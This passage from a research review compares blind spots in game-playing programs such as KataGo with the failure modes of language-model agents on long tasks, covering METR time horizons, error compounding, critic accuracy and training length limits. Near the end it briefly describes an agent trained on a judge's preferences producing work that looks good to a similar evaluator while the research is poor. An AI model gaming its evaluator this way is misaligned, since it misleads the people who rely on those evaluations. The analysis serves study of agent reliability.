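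The 2026 change to transformer networks brought another general improvement. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes fewer misreads in complicated fights, but it gives no measurements, and AI Sensei sells game analysis. KataGo's training site rates its networks by their games against other KataGo networks and reports no test against newly trained attackers. A network with a higher rating might also judge rings better, but the earlier transformer gives little reason to assume so.

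### Choosing starting positions automatically

Seeding by hand requires someone to find the weak positions first. Wu's run on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem also automatically gave extra training weight to positions where the network's policy differed strongly from the search result, which Wu had found to be a mild improvement. GNU Backgammon similarly filtered for moves on which two search depths disagreed. Neither method started new games from the positions it selected.

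*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* describes a 2026 method that does. For a position at turn t of a finished game, it defines regret as

R(t) = 1 / (T − t) · Σ (V(i) − z)²

where the sum runs from turn t to the last turn T, V(i) is the value the search gave the move it chose at turn i, and z is the final result. Regret is high when the program misjudged the outcome over much of the remaining game.

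The program can calculate regret only for positions that were actually played. To compare them with positions that appeared only in the search tree, the researchers trained an extra output to rank positions by regret. Ranking worked better than predicting exact values, because most positions have almost no regret and the few high values change quickly as training corrects the errors.

After each game, the program picks the highest-ranked position and stores it if its regret is high enough. About half of new games start from the empty board and half from a stored position. In the main experiments, the chance of choosing a stored position was proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret of another was 1,024 times as likely to be chosen.

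The researchers compared this method with plain AlphaZero and with Go-Exploit, an earlier method that chooses stored positions uniformly. In 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the new method finished an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early in training but later lost that lead. The researchers suspected this was because a weak program can learn from almost any position, while a stronger one has fewer errors left and uniform sampling seldom finds them.

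They also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. After 40 more rounds, the regret-guided version won 78.2%, compared with 70.2% for AlphaZero and 69.2% for Go-Exploit. The 95% intervals are about ±2.5 points, so the gain is much larger than the sampling error. The strong network must still have had correctable errors that ordinary self-play was too slow to find.

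The stored positions also became easier for the program. Between entering and leaving the store, their average regret fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello, and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. Part of this fall would probably occur without any learning, because a position may enter after one unusually surprising game and leaves once later games have brought its regret down. The increase in playing strength is better evidence that the method works.

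But a blind spot shared by both sides can have low regret. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so the result matches the estimate and the method detects no error. Starting from positions in the search tree may expose some neglected moves, but a move that never enters the search cannot be chosen. The tests measured general strength, not success against an attacker.

Backgammon would pose another problem, because a single result depends heavily on the dice. If a position has a true equity of +0.5 and each game ends at +1 or −1, even a perfect estimate has an average squared error of 0.75. Regret from one game would then pick out many lucky and unlucky games as well as real mistakes. Averaging many rollouts would reduce that noise but take much more computation. The researchers left games with chance to future work.

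### Why some repairs last

The repeated failures may be due to forgetting. In the forum discussion with Wu, another participant imagined a network that learns to defend against rings in one corner, then loses to rings in another, and forgets the first defence while learning the second. This cycle could continue around the board forever.

The nine-round experiment does not fit that prediction. Its networks usually kept their defences against earlier attackers, probably because their training data still included games from all the previous rounds, but they lost to new versions of the attack. A person finds rings with different shapes or different groups inside about equally easy to handle, but what the networks learned from one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

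The rarity of rings in general therefore cannot fully explain the misjudgments in that experiment, because the network met an attacker that relied on rings in nearly a fifth of its games. However, each attacker mostly repeated its own version, so a new shape could still be rare. The network might also lack a practical way to learn a rule that works for every ring. Training on a much more varied set of rings might separate these two explanations, but adding more copies of the same attack would not.

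Producing varied attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, training against a whole population of strategies, or updating the network while an opponent is still learning to exploit it. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so it remains possible that training against a large enough collection of attacks would protect the network fully.

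Some repairs need no training examples because ordinary code computes the answer. KataGo's ladder inputs do this for every plain ladder, whatever its length or location. Adding a rule also stopped KataGo from passing too early, with no need to retrain the network. Such a repair covers a whole class of positions only when a programmer can define the class and compute the right answer, as GNU Backgammon's developers found when they tried to write a containment strategy.

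Giving KataGo's network the exact liberty count for every chain, not just counts up to three, would directly test Wu's explanation. Those counts are easy to compute, even for a chain that forms a ring. If a newly trained attacker could still win with circular groups, miscounting could not be the only cause.

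## How language-model agents fail on long tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that generates text, chooses a series of actions. Other software carries out each action, such as running a command or editing a file, and adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads before choosing the next action. The context also includes what the model has already written. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before anyone finds out whether it has succeeded.

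### How long the tasks are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This horizon measures difficulty, unlike the horizon of a game position. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

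OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

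Horizons are much shorter if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, but this is an extrapolation from general capability scores, not a direct measurement.

METR gets both horizons from a curve that it fits to an agent's results on all its tasks:

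P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternative curves would reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it had little data at the top of the range. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

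The human times are also uncertain, and most of those in the newest set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimate of a working week is therefore rough, but the rapid growth is well established.

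### Slips, rising error rates and fixed misjudgements

An agent that fails half of its week-long tasks could do so in several ways. It might make independent mistakes that are unlikely at any one step but add up over many. Its error rate might rise during the task as its own mistakes fill the context. Or it might do nearly everything well but misjudge certain situations every time.

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, that slips are independent, and that any slip ruins the task. It then completes 100 steps with probability

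0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose another agent never slips, but each step has a 1% chance of containing a situation it always misjudges. The share of 100-step tasks without such a situation is also 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The two agents have the same success rate at every length, so nobody could tell them apart by plotting success against length.

Repeated attempts at the same task can separate them. If slips are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

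1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The agent with the fixed misjudgement fails all five attempts at any task that contains the fatal situation, so its figure stays at 37%.

A rising error rate also changes the curve. In the table, the chance of a fatal mistake grows by 0.02 percentage points with each step and reaches 2% at step 100.

| Cause of failure | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 100 steps, at least one success in five tries |
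|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, 1% per step | 61% | 37% | 13% | 90% |
| Rising error rate | 77% | 36% | 2% | 89% |
| Fixed misjudgement, 1% chance per step | 61% | 37% | 13% | 37% |

Rerunning a task does not show whether the agent failed because of slips or a rising error rate, because a new attempt starts with an empty context and may avoid the early mistakes. Telling them apart requires measuring the error rate at each step, or removing the mistakes from the context to see whether the agent recovers.

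The test can also miss a consistent misjudgement. An agent may take a different route on each attempt, or meet the situation it misjudges only when a web page doesn't load. Some attempts then succeed, even though the agent would fail every time it reached that situation. A better test is to save the state of the task just before the failure and restart the agent from there many times, much as players set up a single position on the board.

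### What repeated runs show

METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, so its average success rate on them is around one half. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, 1 task in 64 would have had six successes and 1 in 64 would have had six failures. About 97% of tasks would have had mixed results, but only a third did. About 98% would have had at least one success, but only about two-thirds did. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, even though the tasks were all of similar length.

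Six runs, however, are too few to show that GPT-5 can't solve a task. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each run would fail all six about 12% of the time, so GPT-5 may be able to solve some of the tasks it never solved.

Not every task that GPT-5 never solved is a blind spot, because an agent also fails every time if it lacks a necessary skill or if the task itself is broken. METR does not describe what the unsolved tasks had in common. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models solve many longer tasks, so a task that one model never solves may be easy for a later one.

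### Does failure come at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that a constant failure rate explained METR's early results well. If an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate halves every time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a task has many steps and that failing any one of them can end the attempt.

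Ord gave up this hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the result. The curve, called a Weibull distribution, can be written as

P(success) = 2^(−(t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k = 1, rises with task length if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, and most were around 0.6. People had a k of about 0.37.

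| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |

GPT-5's two horizons fit k = 0.6 better than a constant failure rate. Given its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and k = 0.6 would give 21, while METR reported 25. But METR took both horizons from its own fitted curve, so this only shows that the two analyses agree.

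Ord describes the failure rate as falling while a task goes on. METR's data compare the success rates of different tasks, however, and do not record when each attempt went wrong. The same pattern would appear if tasks simply differed in difficulty. Suppose that an agent fails at 0.2% of steps in half of all tasks and at 5% of steps in the other half, and that both rates are constant. It completes

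- 79% of tasks with 10 steps
- 41% of tasks with 100 steps
- 34% of tasks with 200 steps

The agent fails about a fifth of all tasks when they are ten steps long. When tasks lengthen from 100 steps to 200, it loses only another fifth of its remaining successes, because it has already failed nearly all the difficult tasks. The overall failure rate per step therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that failure rates differ between tasks in this way.

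In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that task length predicts difficulty unevenly, using 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. If the failure rate were constant per minute of human time, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% (0.95¹⁵) of half-hour tasks.

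These results are evidence against the idea that agents fail simply by accumulating equally likely slips. They also show no sign that agents generally get worse as a task goes on, which would push k above 1. But differences between tasks could hide such a decline, so testing for it requires a more controlled experiment.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a very easy task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Everything it needs is in the context, and the only way to make the task harder is to make it longer.

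Sinha and colleagues first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

For independent slips with step accuracy p, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is

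H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives a 50% horizon of 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete. Qwen3-32B's 50% horizon is below 15 steps, which implies an average accuracy of less than 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when the history was all correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text. Larger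 models were more susceptible to it, even though they made fewer mistakes overall.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns. An attempt counted as a failure at its first mistake, and until then its history contained no errors. The effect matters in tasks where an agent can continue after a mistake, which include most real work.

Sinha and colleagues also combined several parallel outputs from a smaller model, but this did not match the gain from using a larger one. If the errors in those outputs were independent, combining them should have removed many. Some errors may therefore recur on the same steps, though this inference depends on how the outputs were combined.

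Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without reasoning, while its thinking version, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5 completed 2,100 steps half the time and its mistakes were independent, it made about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

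The strongest evidence for self-conditioning comes from models answering without reasoning, which is not how current agents usually work. The task of adding numbers is also unusual because an agent that can run code could write a short program to do it. KataGo likewise uses ordinary code to compute its ladder inputs.

### Running a simulated business

Running a business is a less artificial test, because an agent can survive many mistakes but has to deal with their consequences. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they have to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run.

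Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some then went into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures cannot be explained by a misjudgement that the simulation always triggers, because the same model succeeded in other runs of the same simulation. A chance mistake that leads to further mistakes explains them better. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

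These models are now old, and researchers have made the simulations harder. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one machine. Other simulations cover a supermarket, a cross-border shop, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

A final bank balance does not show which kind of failure reduced it. An agent may lose the same amount through dozens of small pricing errors or through one large order of goods that nobody buys, and the loss from that order may appear only weeks later. *AutoVend* notes that some newer evaluations attribute gains and losses to individual actions or score separate parts of the business. Applied to several runs of each model, these methods could show whether the same type of decision loses money every time.

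### Work that agents keep getting wrong

The clearest repeated failures in 2026 involve judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. The misreadings were occasional, so they look more like slips than a fixed misjudgement, and one research task is not enough to establish a class of errors.

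The update by Kinniment and colleagues included a more systematic test. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and that its staff judged none of the designs good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Here, different models fell short on the same recognisable kinds of work, much as several Go programs misjudged circular groups.

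But there were few tasks of this kind, and the results are improving. METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The designs may also have fallen short for many different reasons. The models would have a blind spot only if they made the same sort of mistake each time, such as choosing a measure that is easy to calculate but irrelevant.

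Results are similar on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index. Models are still improving on tasks with checkable answers, where METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1.

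The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied widely with the type of work, according to internal figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

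Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks were 33 times as long for OpenAI's model and 41 times as long for Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

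An 80% horizon is hard to reach, though, when some tasks fail whatever their length. Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any task length, even if it completed everything else.

The two OpenAI figures also fit badly with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would complete only about 8% of three-hour tasks, but Udinmwen reports 46% for tasks of two to four hours. If both figures describe similar work, they imply a k of about 0.5, close to Hamilton's estimate from METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents would then be failing many short tasks for reasons other than length, while completing nearly half of those that take a person a few hours.

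## Whether the explanation from games applies to language-model agents

Language-model agents fail some tasks on every attempt, just as game programs fail in certain positions however often they play them. The causes may differ, though. In backgammon and Go, researchers traced many errors to rare positions, to training targets that contained the program's own mistakes, and to plans the program had stopped trying. For agents, there is direct evidence that unfamiliar situations cause failures, indirect evidence that biased training targets do, and little more than the analogy with games to suggest that untried plans do.

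### The tasks that agents train on

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers and completed tasks. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

In self-play, a game program's own moves determine which positions it trains on. A language-model agent's developers choose its tasks, so a kind of work can be common in training even if the agent does it badly, or missing for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected 15,000 tasks for Tencent's agent of the same name, which types commands into a Linux terminal. Each task needed a reference solution and a verifier, a program that tests the finished work. They rejected any task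 whose verifier was too weak to check the goal, so work that no program can check never entered the training set.

Scripting and automation made up 17.9% of these tasks, debugging 1.3% and performance work 1.0%. According to Yang and colleagues, this imbalance predicted where the remaining failures fell. Yet the trained agent solved every debugging task in their main benchmark, although there were probably only a few, since the whole benchmark has 89 tasks. Even 1.3% of the 15,000 training tasks is about 195, and the model's pretraining data must have included a great deal about debugging. A type of work can therefore be scarce in reinforcement learning but still familiar to the model, whereas extreme backgames were both scarce and unfamiliar for PureTD.

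### What the length limits cut off

Training episodes in published research are usually short. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, gave their terminal agents at most 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a software-repair agent that had 60 turns in training and 150 in testing. The agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) had 50 turns in training and 100 in testing. T1 is an exception, with more than 300 tool calls in some episodes. Companies may also allow their strongest models far longer episodes.

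The limits mainly save money, since each extra turn makes every attempt at a task more expensive. Long attempts are also more likely to reach the limit or fail for technical reasons, which leaves the work ungraded.

Turns are hard to convert into the human working times that METR uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's workspace, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. At that pace, a 60-turn limit would end an attempt after about 13 minutes.

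The study also distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an attempt takes, since repeated failures can turn 20 operations into 80. A limit of 60 turns would let a clean attempt finish but cut off one with many mistakes, including some the agent was about to correct. The training data would then contain few examples of slow recovery, even if the task was common.

T1's training has a similar effect for a different reason. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the system starts more than it needs, keeps the first ones to finish and cancels the rest. A comparable shortcut removed long endings from the training of Braun's chess program, which then lost the ability to win them. Yang and colleagues improved the agent overall but did not compare it with one trained on every attempt, so it is unknown whether the cancelled attempts matter for T1.

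### Whether skill at short tasks carries over

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested this directly. Their agents apply operations to tables in a fixed order, such as sorting a table and then removing some of its rows. At each step the model is given the tables produced so far and two possible tool calls, and must output the correct one. The model in this test had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on correct examples, not by reinforcement learning. It could retry rejected calls, but could make at most twice as many calls in total as the task required.

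| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-step tasks | 8-step tasks | 16-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4-step tasks only | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tasks of the same length as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Accumulated mistakes do not explain the failures in the second row. Nie and colleagues also started the model at later points of a 16-step task, with all previous steps done correctly. After step four, it chose the right call only 50.4% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between two calls.

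When the prompt showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next step, the same model chose correctly 98.3% of the time and finished 18 of 20 tasks, so the number of steps was not the real obstacle either. Showing only those tables also revealed which ones mattered, but this explained only part of the improvement. When the prompt named the relevant tables but still showed all of them, the model finished 7 of 20 tasks, up from 0, and it finished 19 when the other tables were also hidden.

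Training on full-length tasks did not help if the display then changed. Three models trained on 16-step tasks with the short display finished all 50 test tasks in that display and none with every table visible. This is direct evidence that a long task is hard for these models when it produces situations unlike their training examples, which is also how rare positions cause trouble in games. However, the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

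Results are mixed on less artificial tasks. Nie and colleagues trained a larger model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. After training on short tasks alone, it finished 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. The long tasks also involved different kinds of experiment, so length may not explain the gap. Training on a mixture of lengths raised the accuracy of individual choices from 70% to 82%, but reduced the number of completed attempts from 46 to 27 out of 90. These results suggest that adding longer examples is not a reliable remedy by itself.

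*IterResearch* (2025) reports successful transfer to much longer episodes. Its web-research agent trained with at most 32 rounds per question. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the agent answered 15.2% correctly with 32 rounds and 42.5% with up to 2,048. It works from a state of constant size instead of a growing context, so round 500 can look much like round 5. That fits the results from the table tasks. But the 15.2% partly reflects questions that no agent could answer in 32 rounds, and the comparison does not show how well an agent trained on longer episodes would have done.

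Other search agents gained almost nothing from extra turns. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four training methods, and none improved by more than 0.3 points when the test allowed more searches than training did. Three of the four got worse as the limit on searches during training rose, so short training episodes don't simply explain the agents' poor performance.

Several researchers now lengthen episodes in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) raises a research agent's limit to 75 turns as the agent improves, because starting at 75 brought little early benefit. *h1* (2025) similarly lengthens chains of school mathematics problems and reports gains on harder competition problems, although these involve no tools. These schedules resemble the earlier suggestion to learn the last stage of a backgame first.

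### Where agents have a value estimate at all

A Go program uses its value network at every move. Most language-model agents use a value estimate only during training, if at all, so its errors can affect the agent only through the actions that training made more or less likely.

The training method PPO uses a second network called a critic. Like a value network, the critic estimates the expected final score from the current state. In its simplest form, the training signal for an action is

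A = G − V(s)

where G is the final score of the attempt and V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action. A positive A makes the action more likely.

GRPO, a newer method, needs no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same signal, the attempt's score minus the average of the group. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. With no learned estimate, there is no estimate to be biased. But if all the attempts fail, every signal is zero. Suppose that an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts and trains in groups of 16. The chance that a group contains a success is

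1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

At one success in 1,000 attempts, it is 1.6%. A situation that the agent always misjudges produces no signal, however often it comes up.

Developers can also give credit for partial progress. Yang and colleagues first scored T1's attempts as pass or fail, and the agent never improved on its performance before reinforcement learning. They then scored each attempt by how many of the verifier's checks it passed. Other developers train a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, or ask a language model to judge the work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a general move towards step-by-step scores.

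### How a critic's errors differ from a value network's

PureTD's targets come from the network's own values one turn later, so small inconsistencies can add up over a long game. Critics for language models often learn from the final score instead, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Their targets then don't depend on a chain of estimates, but the score still depends on how the agent continued. A good first step gets little credit if the agent usually fails the task later, just as a good prime gains little in a rollout if the program playing it breaks the prime.

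The agent's own training signal may still rely on the critic's intermediate estimates. PPO can mix the final score with estimates from later states, which reduces random noise but introduces the critic's errors. Wei and colleagues adjusted the mix according to the length of the attempt. At the first step of a long attempt, the estimate based on the final score had a weight of about 14% in one version and 51% in another.

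They then compared PPO with GRPO on attempts of different lengths. In a simulated pendulum task with five actions per attempt, GRPO did better at every batch size (the number of attempts used for each update). With 200 actions per attempt, GRPO needed a batch size of 65,536 to catch up with PPO. For the terminal agents, PPO did better with smaller batches and the two were level at 2,048 attempts, but this comparison used only one training run per setting.

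The long horizon therefore made a critic more useful, not less. This does not contradict the earlier arithmetic for games, because long attempts also make the final score a noisier guide to any one action. A critic can be wrong and still reduce that noise enough to help. *EVPO* (2026) reports a simple test of whether it does, based on the critic's explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

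If this is positive, subtracting the critic's estimates makes the scores less variable, and the critic tends to help training. If it is negative, the critic adds noise and tends to hurt training.

### How accurate critics are on unfinished work

Researchers check a critic by stopping an answer partway, having the model finish it many times, and averaging the scores. This is effectively a rollout, and it measures how well the model itself would do from that point.

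*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to mathematics answers and found that critics miss sharp changes. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success until it makes a mistake that cuts the chance to 10%. An accurate critic's estimate would fall by 0.7 at the mistake. If the estimate instead stays near 0.4 throughout, a training signal based on neighbouring estimates would penalise the end of a failed answer rather than the mistake.

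Li and colleagues trace part of this flatness to the loss. Every position in an answer has the same target, the final score R. If v_t is the critic's estimate at position t, v̄ is its average over the answer and T is the number of positions, then

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term grows whenever the estimates vary within an answer, so reducing the loss pushes them together. With unlimited answers, the loss would be lowest when each estimate matched the true chance of success at its position, and a perfect critic's estimates would still vary within an answer. The estimates flatten because each answer supplies only one score for thousands of nearly identical states. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on three well-separated positions per answer, its squared error fell by 36% at positions 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

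The same flattening appeared in a simple maze and grew worse as the maze got larger. A larger maze has both more states and longer routes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of more states for the critic to learn.

Other measurements show weak critics. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a PPO critic was no better than GRPO's group average in its first pass through the data and only slightly better later. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary critic near the end of the answer gave a successful attempt a higher value than a failed one 78% of the time, compared with about 94% for a critic with access to extra information. The ordinary critic's mean squared error there was 0.15, a typical error of almost 0.4 in the chance of success.

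These tests mostly use single written answers, which are shorter than agent tasks and easy to check at the end. They show that critics can be badly wrong about unfinished work, but not that these errors cause agents' repeated failures. The evidence on biased targets is therefore indirect, and a faulty critic cannot explain the repeated failures of agents trained by comparing whole attempts.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

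Many tasks have no verifier, so a language model may have to judge them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, starting from questions behind real plans for four-month projects. A judgement about such a plan has a very long horizon because the work has not begun.

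Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time.

Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, the best result among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, and the lowest score was about 41%. If the 92 pairs were independent, guessing would have a standard error of about five points, which would put 60% roughly two standard errors above chance and all the other models within two. But the pairs reuse only 50 proposals, so they aren't fully independent, and the best of 19 scores probably includes some luck.

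Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record only which one a confident researcher preferred, not which would have led to better research. A model that disagrees with a label may be right. The filters also favour clear cases. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and without the confidence filter. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web.

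One of the models' errors does resemble a blind spot. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test had 18 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs.

An agent trained on such judgements would learn to write proposals that the judge prefers. If developers then evaluated the agent with a similar judge, the results would look good even if the research was poor. *The Horizon Gap* lists this kind of shared bias among the main open problems. Backgammon has the same problem when XG++ rates a program that misjudges a position the same way XG++ does.

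### Whether agents avoid plans they undervalue

A length limit can teach an agent to avoid a good plan. Suppose that a careful plan succeeds 80% of the time but exceeds the limit in half of all attempts, regardless of whether it would have worked. A hasty plan succeeds 50% of the time and always finishes. If unfinished attempts count as failures, training sees

- careful plan: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- hasty plan: 50%

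The agent learns the hasty plan and may keep using it when it later has plenty of time.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares web agents trained with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agent limited to 5 steps learned quickly at first, but its performance then declined. In tests, it often stopped early although it could have continued for much longer. The agent limited to 20 steps took more actions but learned slowly, because it was harder to tell which actions had mattered.

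Training on longer examples can cause the opposite fault. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded attempts of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest recordings gave up too soon, while those trained on the longest often kept working after they had solved the task and sometimes broke their own solution. On one text-editing task, an agent trained on medium-length recordings succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while one trained on recordings twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps.

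Neither study establishes the loop that Shi and colleagues described, in which an agent avoids a plan, never learns to carry it out, and so keeps getting poor results from it. The agents may have copied the length of their training attempts without judging which plan was better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents gain most over the original model when they have many turns, and that the advantage shrinks or reverses when they have few. So an agent's habits depend on the turn budget, but this result doesn't measure whether agents undervalue plans.

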